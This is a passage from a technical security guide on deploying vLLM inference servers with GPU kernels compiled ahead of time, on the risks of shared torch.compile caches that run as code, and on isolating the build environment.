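Setting `--enforce-eager` turns off compilation and gives up these gains. vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* guide recommends the option for development and for measuring how much of the startup time compilation takes. AWS accepts it in production for servers short of memory and for models that don't compile cleanly, but advises against using it just to start faster.

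The option disables CUDA graphs as well as the compiler. A CUDA graph is a recording of a sequence of GPU operations that the server can replay with a single command. Without these graphs, the main processor has to start every kernel individually, which noticeably slows each token when the batch is small. Recording a CUDA graph doesn't need a compiler. vLLM's *Optimization Levels* page lists compilation and CUDA graphs as separate settings, so an operator can turn off torch.compile and keep the graphs, provided the attention kernels support being recorded. Most of the remaining slowdown would then come from the lost fusions.

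A node still needs compilers when torch.compile is turned off. Triton has to build driver.c and vLLM's hand-written kernels, and FlashInfer and DeepGEMM call nvcc for any kernel they don't already have. An operator who uses --enforce-eager as a security measure could lose up to a quarter of the server's throughput and still have to keep gcc in the image.

All these measurements compare specialised kernels with general ones. None compares kernels compiled on an inference node with the same kernels compiled on another machine, and there is no reason to expect a difference in speed once the server is running. According to AWS, torch.compile output works on another node if the GPU type, the model, the PyTorch version and the number of GPUs that share the model all match. A public project such as vLLM can't know these details for each of its users, but an organisation that runs its own service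 normally decides all four before it deploys.

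## Compiling GPU code before deployment

Compiling ahead of time (AOT) means producing GPU code on a build machine and copying the result to the inference node. Each compiler saves its output in a different form, with different rules about where it will run. The operator cannot remove one compiler from the node because it is part of the GPU driver.

### Machine code and PTX

Like Triton, nvcc compiles a kernel first to PTX, an instruction set for a virtual GPU, and then to a cubin, which contains machine code for a real one. Nvidia assigns each GPU a compute capability, a version number that is 8.0 for the A100, 8.9 for the L4, 9.0 for the H100 and 10.0 for the B200.

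According to Nvidia's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing*, a cubin runs on GPUs whose compute capability has the same major number and the same or a higher minor number. A cubin for 8.6 therefore works on an L4 but not on an A100 or an H100. PTX for 7.0 works on every later GPU, including models designed after the program was compiled, because the driver translates it into machine code at run time.

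A program can include both cubins and PTX. One of Nvidia's examples contains cubins for compute capabilities 7.0, 8.0 and 8.6, plus PTX for 7.0. On an L4, the driver loads the 8.6 cubin. An H100 can't run any of these cubins, so the driver compiles the PTX when the program starts or first uses the code. This happens even if the image contains no compiler, and it doesn't start a compiler process, so a detection rule like Datadog's would miss it.

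The driver's compiler matters less for security than gcc because it produces only GPU code and needs no headers or downloads. An intruder could give it their own PTX, but they could just as easily load a cubin compiled elsewhere. The driver saves its output in a cache directory that doesn't need to allow execution, by default `.nv/ComputeCache` in the user's home directory.

Leaving the driver to compile PTX on the inference node has larger practical drawbacks. In its compatibility guide for the Ada generation, Nvidia warns that compiling PTX from large libraries can take significant time. A node with an old driver may be unable to compile it at all. *CUDA*, a set of technical notes, quotes Nvidia's warning that applications which compile to PTX "will not work on older drivers". And because the final machine code depends on the node's driver version, a build team can't test or hash it in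 advance.

Compiling to PTX also doesn't make many of the fastest kernels portable. Since the H100's generation, Nvidia has offered features that exist only on one compute capability, and using them requires compiling for a target with an "a" suffix, such as sm_90a. Code compiled for sm_90a runs only on capability 9.0, even in PTX form. Code compiled for a target with an "f" suffix, introduced with the B200's generation, can also run on later GPUs with the same major capability number. Most of these features involve Tensor Cores, the GPU's matrix multiplication units, so they matter a great deal for language models.

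When a program has neither a suitable cubin nor usable PTX, the driver returns the error "No kernel image is available for execution on the device". Nvidia demonstrates this with a small program that doesn't check for errors. The kernel never ran, but the program printed the rest of its output and finished normally. PyTorch checks for such errors, but a hand-written extension might not, and a server using such an extension could return wrong results without crashing.

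vLLM's build mostly avoids PTX. According to vLLM's installation guide, the build ignores general requests to include it and generates it only for specific kernels that need it. On an unsupported GPU, most of vLLM's own kernels should therefore fail to load instead of compiling unnoticed.

### FlashInfer's precompiled packages

FlashInfer's nvcc build is the easiest of vLLM's run-time compilation steps to replace, because FlashInfer publishes most of the compiled kernels. Its *Installation* page lists three packages. The core library, flashinfer-python, compiles or downloads kernels on first use. The second package, flashinfer-cubin, supplies the binaries that the library would otherwise download. To replace the nvcc step, the operator needs the third, flashinfer-jit-cache, which contains kernels already compiled from FlashInfer's source code. It is a small package that installs a further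 package for each GPU architecture.

This probably explains why flashinfer-cubin alone didn't help the user in *Ahead of time compilation of "CUDA Kernels"?*. The server was compiling FlashInfer's sampling code from source, and a compiled copy of that code belongs in flashinfer-jit-cache.

The command `vllm download-kernels` installs the versions of both packages that match the installed FlashInfer and CUDA. It has to run in the same Python environment as vLLM and be rerun after every upgrade. In a Dockerfile, it belongs right after the line that installs vLLM.

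The build machine doesn't need a GPU. FlashInfer's *Command Line Interface* guide describes `flashinfer download-kernels`, which installs two packages of compiled kernels, covering every GPU architecture unless the operator selects specific ones. Adding `--sm sm90a`, for example, restricts one of the packages, `flashinfer-jit-cache`, to the H100's architecture. If one package fails to install, the command still tries the other and reports the failure at the end, so the build script should run `flashinfer show-config` to confirm that both are present.

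Both flashinfer-cubin and flashinfer-jit-cache must match the installed version of flashinfer-python, but the CUDA version doesn't have to match exactly. FlashInfer publishes flashinfer-jit-cache for CUDA 12.9, 13.0 and 13.4, and a machine with CUDA 13.3 gets the 13.0 package. There is no flashinfer-jit-cache for PyTorch builds that use CUDA older than 12.9, so vLLM's command installs only flashinfer-cubin, and the node still needs nvcc to compile everything else.

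According to vLLM's guide, FlashInfer fails to import after a mismatch, so the operator notices at once, but according to FlashInfer's own guide, it logs a warning, ignores the packages, and goes back to downloading and compiling. The guides may describe different releases. The second behaviour is worse for an operator who wants to keep building separate from inference, because on a node that still has nvcc and a network connection, one careless upgrade brings back run-time compilation while the service keeps working.

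FlashInfer's *CLAUDE.md*, a developer guide written for an AI coding agent, documents `FLASHINFER_DISABLE_JIT`, which prevents FlashInfer from compiling code at runtime, and `FLASHINFER_NO_DOWNLOAD`, which makes it stop with an error if a binary is missing. A third setting, `FLASHINFER_DISABLE_VERSION_CHECK`, lets FlashInfer load kernels despite a version mismatch and should be left unset on production servers.

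The same guide tells developers never to write to the directories of installed packages, because they may be read-only. Precompiled kernels load from these directories, so they suit a container with a read-only file system.

### Exporting a PyTorch model

FlashInfer can publish its kernels because many models use the same ones. The output of torch.compile is specific to one model, so the organisation has to produce it itself. PyTorch offers several ways to do that.

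AOTInductor is the oldest of the tools described here. The developer passes a model and some example inputs to `torch.export`, which captures the whole computation as one graph. Inductor then compiles the graph and packs the result, including a shared library, into a `.pt2` archive. PyTorch's *AOTInductor* (2025) shows how to load the archive from Python or C++. A C++ server doesn't need a Python interpreter, and leaving it out denies an intruder the tool they would otherwise use most.

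Each dimension of the input must be the same size as in the example input, unless the developer marks it as variable. PyTorch's sample code, for instance, allows batches of 1 to 1,024. Inputs must also match the example's number format and stride (how the numbers are laid out in memory). AOTInductor doesn't check these requirements by default. Operators should set `AOTI_RUNTIME_CHECK_INPUTS` to 1, at least in testing, so that a mismatch causes an error.

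The kernels in the archive are also specific to the hardware. According to a post in the PyTorch forum thread *AOT Inductor compiled kernel format*, AOTInductor produces cubins for Nvidia GPUs, so a file compiled on an A100 may not work on an H100. For Intel GPUs, it produces an intermediate form that, much like PTX, needs further compilation.

Linux can't load a shared library from inside an archive, so a server must first unpack an archived library into a directory that permits execution. If the server has no directory that is both writable and executable, it may fail at this step even though it compiles nothing.

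A newer function, `aot_compile`, keeps the model in Python. PyTorch's *Ahead-of-Time Compilation with torch.compile* (2026) describes it as experimental. The function runs the whole torch.compile process in advance, including Triton's compilation and the timing of kernel variants, and saves the result to a file that another machine can load. The model has to form a single graph, so if torch.compile can't capture an operation, the build stops with an error and the problem is found before deployment.

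The saved function includes guards, which are checks that the inputs still match what the compiler assumed. An input with a different shape, number format or device causes a guard failure unless somebody turned the checks off. Checking inputs this way is safer than AOTInductor's default.

`aot_compile` can also target a device that the build machine lacks. The developer traces the model with fake tensors, which have a shape and a type but no data. Timing kernel variants to find the fastest still requires the real GPU, so a developer building without it must skip that tuning or get the timings from elsewhere.

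When a model runs across several GPUs, PyTorch normally writes each GPU's position in the group into that GPU's graph as a constant, so eight GPUs would need eight compiled files. The setting `compile_on_one_rank` makes PyTorch calculate the position at run time, so all eight can load the same file. PyTorch's example is a training job, but an inference server that splits a model across GPUs has the same problem.

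PyTorch's *torch.compiler API reference* (2023, updated July 2026) also documents `precompile`, which returns Python source code and a binary cache of compiled kernels, neither of which contains weights. A reviewer can at least read the source before deployment.

`precompile` records only the operations that ran on the example input. If a model uses one method for short prompts and another for long ones, and the developer captures it with a short prompt, the saved version contains only the short-prompt method. According to PyTorch's *torch.compiler.precompile* page, the caller is responsible for avoiding this mistake and for supplying a model with the same structure as the example, and PyTorch checks neither. The function does raise an error if an input has a different number format or memory layout from the example. Input sizes are fixed unless the developer marks a dimension as variable.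 PyTorch plans a version that analyses the Python code itself, but selecting it currently produces a "not implemented" error.

PyTorch warns that loading a `precompile` result executes it as code. The cache contains a hash of the matching source, so PyTorch can detect mismatched files. An attacker who can replace both files can also write a new hash, so the hash does not protect against tampering.

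A .pt2 file doesn't fit directly into vLLM, which splits the graph at each attention operation and manages memory for many requests at once. AOTInductor better suits an organisation that runs its own small server around a fixed model, such as a classifier. vLLM operators more often reuse compiler output saved from an earlier server run, which has its own risks.

### TensorRT engines

TensorRT, Nvidia's compiler for trained models, has long separated building from running. Its builder reads a model, times candidate kernels on a GPU of the target type, and writes the chosen ones to a file called an engine. The inference node needs only a runtime library to load the engine. Nvidia also supplies a smaller "lean" runtime that can run engines but can't build them.

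By default, the TensorRT runtime rejects an engine built with a different version of TensorRT. Nvidia expects the operator to run the engine on the same GPU model it was built on. The developer declares a minimum and maximum size for each variable input dimension, and an input outside that range fails.

When a developer requests an engine that works across TensorRT versions, TensorRT normally packs a copy of the lean runtime into the engine file. The application must explicitly allow this code before TensorRT will run it. Because the file contains executable code as well as a model, it needs the same checks as any other executable.

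TensorRT doesn't support every PyTorch operation. Torch-TensorRT, which connects the two, can compile the supported parts of a model into engines and leave the rest to AOTInductor. PyTorch's *AOTInductor Deployment* guide explains how to save both in one .pt2 file, which runs without Python or Torch-TensorRT on the node. This currently works only on Linux.

### Downloaded kernels

Hugging Face hosts compiled kernels as well as model weights. Its *CLI reference for kernel-builder* lists commands for building a kernel, uploading it, and checking its binary interface (the conventions that let separately compiled code work together). A publisher typically compiles each kernel for several combinations of PyTorch, CUDA and processor type. The client library selects the matching build, and loading fails if none matches.

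Client programs usually download a prebuilt GPU kernel the first time they need it. The node then needs no compiler, but it still needs outbound access, and it runs machine code from the internet inside the process that handles users' prompts. Somebody else compiled that code on a machine the operator knows nothing about. If the publisher's account is compromised, the next node to start may receive a different kernel from the one earlier nodes received.

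By default, FlashInfer fetches missing cubins from an Nvidia server and checks their checksums. The check catches a damaged or altered file, but not a malicious file that the publisher has listed with a correct checksum.

The download should therefore happen during the image build. The build environment can fetch a fixed version once, record its digest (a hash that identifies one exact file), test it, and put it in the image that every node receives. If that version were malicious, it would still reach the nodes unless the tests exposed it, but the publisher could no longer change what runs on existing nodes.

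An organisation that wants to trust fewer publishers can compile some of these kernels itself. FlashInfer's installation page gives the commands for building a flashinfer-jit-cache package from source for a single GPU architecture. Building flashinfer-cubin locally doesn't help, because it only repackages binaries from FlashInfer's artifact server, according to the package's description on PyPI.

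### What has to match

The table gives the usual conditions for each kind of compiled code.

| Compiled code | What must match | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Cubin | Same major compute capability, same or higher minor number; exact capability for "a" targets | The kernel doesn't load |
| PTX | Same or higher compute capability; a recent enough driver | The kernel doesn't load |
| FlashInfer packages | FlashInfer version, CUDA major version, GPU architecture | FlashInfer refuses to import, or compiles on the node |
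| AOTInductor archive | GPU architecture; size, number format and memory layout of inputs | The kernel doesn't load; input errors go unchecked by default |
| `aot_compile` file | GPU architecture; shape, number format and device of inputs | A guard fails |
| `precompile` output | Model structure; size, number format and memory layout of inputs; the same path through the code | PyTorch raises an error for mismatched inputs, but doesn't check the model structure or the path |
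| TensorRT engine | TensorRT version, GPU model, declared input range | The runtime rejects the engine or the input |
| Hub kernel | PyTorch version, CUDA version, processor type | No matching build loads |

According to vLLM's guide, its compiled code can be incompatible even with the same version of PyTorch if that copy was built with different settings. An image should therefore contain the exact PyTorch package that the build used.

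Consider a service that runs on the A100, H100 and B200 and is moving from CUDA 12.9 to 13.0. It serves two model configurations, each with its own weights, number format and number of GPUs. If every kernel depended on all of these, the build would have to produce 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 sets of kernels. Only the compiled model graphs actually do, as this count shows for one version each of vLLM, PyTorch and FlashInfer on one processor type:

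| Artifact | Depends on | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM wheel | CUDA version | 2 |
| flashinfer-cubin | None of the three | 1 |
| flashinfer-jit-cache, per-GPU packages | GPU, CUDA version | 6 |
| Compiled model graphs | GPU, CUDA version, model configuration | 12 |

The total is 21 artifacts, including 12 graphs that the organisation has to compile itself. Moving to CUDA 13.0 reduces the total to 11, including six graphs. If the organisation instead runs two PyTorch versions side by side during an upgrade, the 12 graphs become 24. Keeping the fleet on one CUDA version and one PyTorch version limits the work more than any choice of compiler.

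New hardware also adds to the number of compiled graphs. An L4 can run ordinary cubins compiled for the A100 because both GPUs have compute capability major number 8. But AWS advises reusing torch.compile output only on the same GPU type, so adding L4 nodes during the CUDA move would require four more graphs.

### Testing that nothing is left to compile

The direct way to check that a server will never compile GPU code is to remove everything compilation needs and see whether the server still works. A list of installed packages can't prove this. The test has to run on each GPU type in the fleet, since the missing kernels may differ from one type to another.

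The test image should contain no gcc, g++, nvcc or ninja. It should also lack the copy of ptxas inside Triton's package, which a search for the usual compiler packages would miss. NVRTC, the library form of Nvidia's compiler, is harder to remove because PyTorch uses it for some of its operations. If NVRTC has to stay, the tester can turn off optional features that call it, such as DeepGEMM's NVRTC mode.

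Next, the tester blocks every network connection except the test client's and supplies the weights from a read-only folder. The container's root file system is also read-only, and files in any temporary directory cannot be executed. The test must start in a new container without a cache folder from an earlier run, or the server may load code compiled during that run. Compiler output in the production image can stay, because production nodes will have it too.

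The driver needs a separate setting, `CUDA_DISABLE_PTX_JIT=1`, to stop it from compiling PTX. According to Nvidia's *CUDA Environment Variables*, a kernel without a compatible cubin then fails to load, and the setting can be used to check for such kernels. CUDA normally loads each kernel on first use, but `CUDA_MODULE_LOADING=EAGER` loads them all at the start, so failures appear then. This can also produce an error for a kernel that the service would never have used. With FlashInfer's two settings that prevent compiling and downloading, anything missing from its packages also causes an error.

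Triton and FlashInfer can compile a kernel when a request first needs it, so the test has to send requests as well as start the server. It can't send every possible request, because a server that accepts up to 256 simultaneous requests of up to 32,768 tokens has more than eight million combinations of those two numbers alone. Kernels tend to change at particular size thresholds, so the test should include sizes on both sides of each threshold, from a single short request to a full batch at maximum length. It should also cover each optional feature the service offers, such as different sampling settings, image inputs and fine-tuned adapters.

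A server can answer every request and still fail the test. Isotr0py (2025), a vLLM contributor, proposed that the server switch to PyTorch's sampling code and log a warning when FlashInfer can't compile its own. With this fallback, the server answers normally but more slowly. The tester therefore has to search the logs for fallback and version warnings, and compare the server's speed and answers with those of an ordinary server. The command `flashinfer module-status --filter not-compiled` helps find the cause by listing the FlashInfer kernels that have no compiled version.

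It also helps to run the test once on an image that should fail, such as one without flashinfer-jit-cache. If a server running that image passes too, either the test requests never reach a FlashInfer kernel or the server is still getting compiled code from somewhere.

Passing the test shows only that the tested requests don't need a compiler. The operator can keep the same restrictions in production, so that any other request that needs a missing kernel fails instead of starting a compiler. Operators who can't accept failed requests could let the driver compile PTX, which needs no tools in the image, and still forbid all other compilation.

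### What still resists in late 2026

vLLM's hand-written Triton kernels are the main gap. `vllm download-kernels` covers only FlashInfer, and vLLM's installation guide offers no similar package for Triton. A vLLM server can pass the test only if its image includes saved Triton output, along with the compiled driver.c. The operator also has to save DeepGEMM's output for each model or turn DeepGEMM off.

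SGLang depends on run-time compilation by design. Its developer guide describes a framework in which contributors write kernels in C++ and the server compiles them when needed. SGLang also uses kernels written in CuTe DSL, Nvidia's Python-based kernel language. The `SGLANG_CUTE_AOT_CACHE_DIR` setting only keeps compiled CuTe DSL kernels for the next restart, despite the "AOT" (ahead-of-time) in its name.

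In September 2026, PyTorch (2026) announced that Inductor can use CuTe DSL kernels for matrix multiplication in version 2.14, and that it times them alongside Triton's. A build that saves only Triton's output could therefore omit the kernel Inductor chose.

In PyTorch 2.14, torch.compile doesn't work on Python 3.15 yet and stops with an error. Operators who need compiled graphs have to stay on Python 3.14 or earlier, so they can't use the .start files introduced in 3.15, which make startup code easier to audit.

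New GPUs can be released before precompiled kernels are available for them. PyTorch 2.14 can compile for Rubin, Nvidia's next GPU generation, with the target sm_107. In FlashInfer's developer guide, the sample command for building flashinfer-jit-cache lists seven architectures, none of which produces cubins that would run on Rubin. Early buyers may have to compile FlashInfer's kernels themselves. For experimental features, FlashInfer's release packages on PyPI omit even the source code to stay under a size limit.

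Some work remains at start-up even when every kernel is already compiled. FlashInfer often has several implementations of the same operation, and vLLM times them on one GPU during start-up and shares the result with the other GPUs. This needs the real GPU but not necessarily a compiler, because all the implementations can be precompiled. FlashInfer can load saved timings from a file, so a test node of the same type could time the implementations before deployment.

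## Compile caches as executable code

Several guides recommend a compromise between compiling on every node and compiling everything in the build. The operator starts the server once, saves what it compiled, and gives those files to every later replica (another copy of the same server). Govedič and colleagues suggest this for services that add machines as demand grows. SGLang's documentation recommends running the model once and copying the resulting folder to other machines. The files are small, about 15 megabytes for a 60-gigabyte model by AWS's estimate. In vLLM, the files normally include the compiled Triton kernels, for which the project offers no package.

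The files saved in the compile cache are programs. A replica runs them with the model server's permissions, so anyone who can change them can run code on every replica that loads them.

### What vLLM saves

vLLM keeps its cache in `.cache/vllm/torch_compile_cache` in the home directory, with a subfolder for each configuration and, inside that, one for each GPU process. Some of the files are there mainly for developers to read, such as a printout of the model's graph and a list of the settings that went into the cache key. The files the server runs are the Python code that Inductor generated, Triton's .cubin files and, when vLLM compiles ahead of time, a file called `model` that contains the whole compiled function.

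A .cubin file runs only on the GPU. A malicious one could corrupt the model's answers, but it can't open a file or a network connection. The Python code has no such limits. vLLM's debugging guide explains how to save this code in an editable form. A developer, or an intruder with write access, can then change it and have the server run the new version.

The `model` file is a pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle can name functions for Python to call while it loads the file, so loading a malicious pickle is enough to run an attacker's code. Replacing pickle with a safer format wouldn't solve the problem because, according to vLLM's source code, the saved data can include the compiled kernels and Python source text that the server compiles and runs.

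Triton's part of the cache has a similar weakness. Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* explains that Triton looks for a cached kernel with a matching signature (here, a description of the function) and arguments, and loads it "without any additional checks". Red Hat considers it unclear whether an attacker could exploit this outright, and expects mainly crashes and corrupted results. That seems to understate the risk, because Triton also caches its compiled driver.c, which runs on the CPU inside the server.

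### How vLLM finds and loads an entry

vLLM has to avoid loading code compiled for a different model or software version. According to vLLM's source code, it computes four hashes, which cover the environment settings, the vLLM configuration, the compiler, and the source files that Dynamo read while tracing the model. It hashes the four together with SHA-256 and uses the first ten characters of the result as the folder name. This name is the cache key. If a developer edits one of those source files, the key changes, vLLM finds no folder with the new name, and it compiles again.

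The ahead-of-time `model` file works slightly differently. vLLM wants to find this file before Dynamo runs, when it doesn't yet know which source files Dynamo would read, so it leaves them out of the key and checks them later. vLLM's loading code does this in the following order:

1. It opens the file at the path that the key gives.
2. It loads the compiled function, which includes unpickling it.
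3. It reads a record of the source files from the loaded function and compares it with the files on the node.
4. If they differ, it discards the function and compiles a new one.

A malicious pickle runs at step 2, before vLLM has compared anything. Comparing first wouldn't catch it either, because the record of source files comes from the same file and an attacker can copy the correct record.

The `model` file can also contain SHA-256 hashes of the compiled pieces. vLLM uses them to avoid storing identical pieces, such as the repeating layers of a language model, more than once. It computes each hash when it saves a piece and doesn't compute it again on loading, so the hashes don't serve as an integrity check.

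Any error during loading has the same result as a mismatch: vLLM logs the warning "Compiling model again due to a load failure" and recompiles the model. Planted code could therefore run, raise an error and leave behind a server that works normally, with one line in the log. That warning is worth investigating on a node whose cache ought to match. Setting `VLLM_FORCE_AOT_LOAD` makes the server stop when a load fails.

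vLLM's *Security* guide is frank about all this. vLLM loads cache contents "without cryptographic integrity verification", and they include "formats that support arbitrary code execution". The guide tells operators to protect the cache directory as carefully as the vLLM installation itself, and never to share it with untrusted users or mount it from untrusted storage. If they move caches between environments, the files should come from a trusted build pipeline.

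The guide also recommends file permissions that let only the user running the vLLM process read and write the cache. This keeps out other users of the machine, but not an intruder who exploits a flaw in the server, because the intruder's code runs as the same user.

### Why the key doesn't detect tampering

A cache key is a hash of the compiler's inputs, so it doesn't change when someone tampers with the output. In an example from vLLM's developer documentation, the cache folder is named 1517964802. Overwriting a file in that folder doesn't change the model, the settings or the source code, so every server still computes the same key and loads the altered file. A digest of the file itself would change, but the operator could only detect this if the original digest had been recorded somewhere the intruder couldn't write.

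vLLM's developers write that, with all these factors in the key, the cache is usually "safe to use". They mean that it won't be out of date. Even that takes continual work. An April 2026 issue, vLLM's *[torch.compile] config hashing refactor follow-ups* (2026), describes a change meant to make it harder for developers to leave a new setting out of the key by accident.

A longer or stronger hash would not protect the cache from an attacker who can write to it, because they can replace a file without changing its key. Ten hexadecimal characters allow about 1.1 trillion keys, which is enough to avoid accidental clashes. AWS's cache for its own AI chips uses MD5, an old hash function for which attackers can construct two inputs with the same hash, but an attacker with write access doesn't need to do that.

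### From one replica to the others

Suppose a service has 20 identical vLLM replicas, and all of them can write to one shared cache folder. An intruder exploits a flaw in one server and replaces the `model` file. The other 19 replicas have the same configuration, so they compute the same cache key. The next one to restart opens the altered file and runs the intruder's code, which has access to that replica's user prompts and credentials. If every replica restarts once a week, the intruder controls all 20 within a week without exploiting the flaw again.

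Poisoning a shared compile cache gets around two of the usual defences. A network policy that stops replicas from connecting to each other doesn't block the attack, because the code spreads through storage. Replacing the compromised container doesn't help, because the new container loads the same file. Scaling up in response to a problem spreads the code further, since each added replica loads that file too.

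### Four ways to arrange a cache

How far an intruder can get depends on who may write to the cache and who loads it.

| Arrangement | Who can write | Who loads it | What one compromised server can infect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cache on each node | Servers on that node | Later servers on that node | Later servers on that node |
| Shared writable volume | Every replica | Every replica | Every replica that starts afterwards |
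| Remote cache service | Every replica, over the network | Every replica | Every replica that fetches the entry, including on later starts from its local copy |
| Cache made in the build environment, mounted read-only | The build environment | Every replica | Nothing, through the cache |

AWS's guide for Kubernetes gives each node its own cache in a folder on the host, so that a new container can reuse what an earlier one compiled. An intruder can't spread to other nodes through this cache, but any files they alter remain after the operator replaces the container. If two services on a node share the folder, one can also infect the other. The first server on each node still has to compile, so every node keeps its compilers.

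**Shared writable volume.** The hosting company Baseten offers a network folder where replicas save their torch.compile output for others to load. One part of the folder belongs to a single deployment, and all of a customer's replicas share another. An operator who keeps compiled code in the shared part lets a little-used test model put code on the main service. Replicate, another hosting company, has model containers load cached files when they start and update the cache, if needed, when they shut down. A compromised container would have a chance to add code that later containers load.

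AWS's suggestion for new nodes has a similar effect without a shared folder. A helper program on each GPU node uploads the cache to Amazon's S3 storage, and new nodes download it before their servers start. Even if only the helper has permission to upload, an intruder in the model server can get files to new nodes, because the helper uploads the files that the server writes. AWS's conditions for reusing the files on another node guard only against stale files.

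**Remote cache service.** PyTorch can share compiled code across a cluster through Redis, a networked database. According to a copy of PyTorch's tutorial on CoCalc, when Inductor finds an entry in Redis, it also saves the entry to the local disk and uses that copy on later runs. An operator who deletes a poisoned entry from Redis must therefore also clear the copies on every node that has already fetched it. A service that accepted writes only from the build environment would avoid the problem, but it would be a version of the build-made cache.

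**Build-made cache.** If the build environment creates the cache and the inference nodes can only read it, an intruder on one node can't use the cache to reach another. This is the only one of the four arrangements in which all the compiled code comes from the build side, and the only one that lets the operator remove the compilers from the nodes. A compromised build could still reach every replica through the cache, as it already can through the container image.

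### AWS's two-tier cache

AWS's *Compilation Cache* guide covers vLLM on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chips. The same software can use either a shared writable volume or a cache made during the build. Each node has a local cache, and the operator can add a remote one, a network folder visible to all nodes. On a local miss, the server checks the remote folder and compiles only if the entry is missing there too.

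Compiled files reach the remote folder only when someone calls `save_cache`, which copies an entry to a temporary folder and then renames it. If another node has already saved an entry under the same key, the function does nothing. This prevents two honest nodes from interfering with each other, but a malicious entry also stays in place when an honest node later tries to save the correct one. An intruder who can write to the remote folder can also overwrite files directly.

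AWS describes a safer workflow in which a build team compiles and tests the model before calling `save_cache`. The inference nodes run with `VLLM_NEURON_DISABLE_WARMUP_COMPILE=1`, which makes the server stop with an error when it would otherwise compile. AWS's example doesn't mount the network folder read-only on those nodes, but operators should, since a node that only loads entries never has to write to the folder.

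### Making the cache in the build environment

For vLLM, the build can start the production image on a GPU of the right type, send it test requests, and save the cache directory. The settings must match production exactly because they are part of the cache key. The key also includes the path of each source file, so vLLM must be in the same directory in both environments, as it is when both use the same image.

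In April 2026 a vLLM developer, zou3519 (2026), in *[torch.compile] Add compile-only mode*, proposed a simpler method, a `vllm compile` command that fills the torch.compile cache and then exits. It uses placeholder tensors instead of real weights and needs less than 10 megabytes of GPU memory, so the build machine wouldn't have to hold the model. The proposal was still a draft, and it left vLLM's hand-written Triton kernels and FlashInfer's kernels for later.

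PyTorch has its own functions for moving a cache between machines. *Keep Warm with Portable torch.compile Caches* (thomasjpfan, 2025) shows that `torch.compiler.save_cache_artifacts` returns the cache as bytes that a program can write to one file. On another machine, `torch.compiler.load_cache_artifacts` takes those bytes and, according to PyTorch source code republished on Gemfury, writes them back into the local cache directories. A single file is easier to approve than a folder of files, but the operator has to check it before loading it, because once PyTorch has unpacked it, its contents look like anything else in the local cache.

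Red Hat's Model Cache Vault, described in *Skip the Jitters* (2026), packs a Triton or vLLM cache into a container image that the operator can sign and publish. A companion program, GKM, downloads that image to each Kubernetes node and mounts it. Red Hat explains that a Triton cache records the paths of its own files, so moving it means rewriting those paths, which would invalidate a signature. The operator therefore has to finish compiling and testing the cache, copy it to its final location, and sign it there.

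A read-only mount can cause trouble with vLLM because, according to a comment in its source code, the server may still need to write to the cache folder after loading, for example while it records CUDA graphs or tunes kernels. One solution is to copy the read-only cache to a temporary directory inside each container at start-up. An intruder could alter that copy, but no other replica would load it, and it would disappear with the container. The temporary directory would have to allow execution if the cache includes shared libraries such as Triton's driver.

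### Published vulnerabilities

No published advisory appears to cover tampering with a torch.compile cache. The closest is Corgea's *vLLM denial of service via outlines unbounded cache on disk*, which covers a separate vLLM cache for Outlines, a library that makes a model's output follow a set format. That cache had no size limit, so a client could send requests until the disk filled and the server stopped. The flaw affected only vLLM's older engine, and the developers fixed it by turning the cache off by default.

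The lack of advisories is weak evidence of low risk, because vLLM's developers have reported similar problems elsewhere in the software as vulnerabilities. GitLab's *CVE-2025-24357* (2025) describes how vLLM ran code hidden in downloaded weight files when it unpickled them. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) covers a flaw that let an intruder on a deployment's main host take over the other hosts. A poisoned compile cache has both effects, but vLLM's documentation defines the cache as trusted, so loading code from it counts as intended behaviour. A vulnerability scanner therefore has no CVE to match against a shared writable cache, and the operator has to find such a cache by checking which machines can write to the folder.

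## Isolating the build environment

Taking installers and compilers off the inference nodes moves every supplier's build scripts onto a few machines whose output goes to the whole fleet, without making any package safer. In a service with 200 nodes, an attacker who alters the container image during the build controls all 200 after the next rollout, whereas one who exploits a single model server controls one node.

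FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists likely targets in its risk description *Build Toolchain and Service Supply Chain Compromise*. They include build machines, artifact registries, signing services and outside tools that run as part of the build, such as security scanners. In 2026, attackers reached LiteLLM's build pipeline through Trivy, one such scanner. A compromised build machine can add code to a product without changing its source code or its list of dependencies, so reviewing those does not reveal the added code. FINOS cites the 2020 SolarWinds and 2021 Codecov attacks as evidence that such a compromise can go unnoticed for months and affect thousands of organisations.

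Separating the two environments is still better, because a build machine can work under restrictions that would stop a model server. The build machine never has to answer requests, so the operator can cut its network connection during a job and delete the machine afterwards.

### One build from start to finish

A hermetic build uses only inputs declared and fixed in advance, and it has no other network access. Fromager, an open-source tool, comes close to this for Python. It rebuilds a package and all its dependencies from source, and Red Hat uses it to produce the wheels for its AI products. Fromager's *Using Build Containers* includes a build log for pydantic-core 2.18.4, the Rust part of a popular data-checking library.

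Fromager first works out which packages it needs, including build tools, and in what order to build them. It saves the results in build-order.json and graph.json. *Why you should use Fromager to build your Python dependency trees* (Mohanty and Devasthale, 2026) presents these files as the basis of a repeatable and auditable build. Like vLLM's lock files, the saved order stops a later run from choosing new versions.

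A version number doesn't guarantee a file's contents, because the owner of a Git repository can move a version tag to different code. The operator should therefore also record a digest for every download and stop the build if a download doesn't match its digest.

While the network is still on, Fromager downloads the source code and applies any patches. Rust's build tool normally downloads libraries during compilation, so Fromager copies their source code into the package's folder beforehand. It then creates a fresh Python environment for this one package and installs the declared build tools there. Finding out which tools a package needs can run some of the package's own code, so the operator should block outside connections during that step too.

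Fromager uses the Linux command `unshare` to run the compilation in a separate network with no route to the outside. It also points pip at a package index on the same machine.

The worker should hold no publishing credentials, as in vLLM's nightly builds. It writes the wheel to temporary storage, and a separate service that never runs package code retrieves it. This service computes the wheel's digest and signs a provenance attestation, a statement of which build system made the file and from which source and inputs. Only this service has the signing key. Fromager's production commands separate the build steps, so an operator can give the download step network access and the compile step none.

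Finally, the operator deletes the worker, which removes any process or altered file that a build script left behind. Fromager's example script weakens this protection slightly because it keeps a folder of saved compiler output on the host and makes it writable in every build container. A malicious build could plant an object file there for a later build to use. Release builds should start with that folder empty, even though this makes them slower.

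### What cutting the network leaves open

Red Hat explains that a compromised build script can't download more code or send out secrets if the build has no network access. It says this restriction could have prevented the 2024 attack on ultralytics, a computer vision package, in which a compromised build step downloaded and ran outside code. But Red Hat also says the attack turned the package into a cryptocurrency miner, and a restriction on the build would not apply to any of the attack's code that ran after installation.

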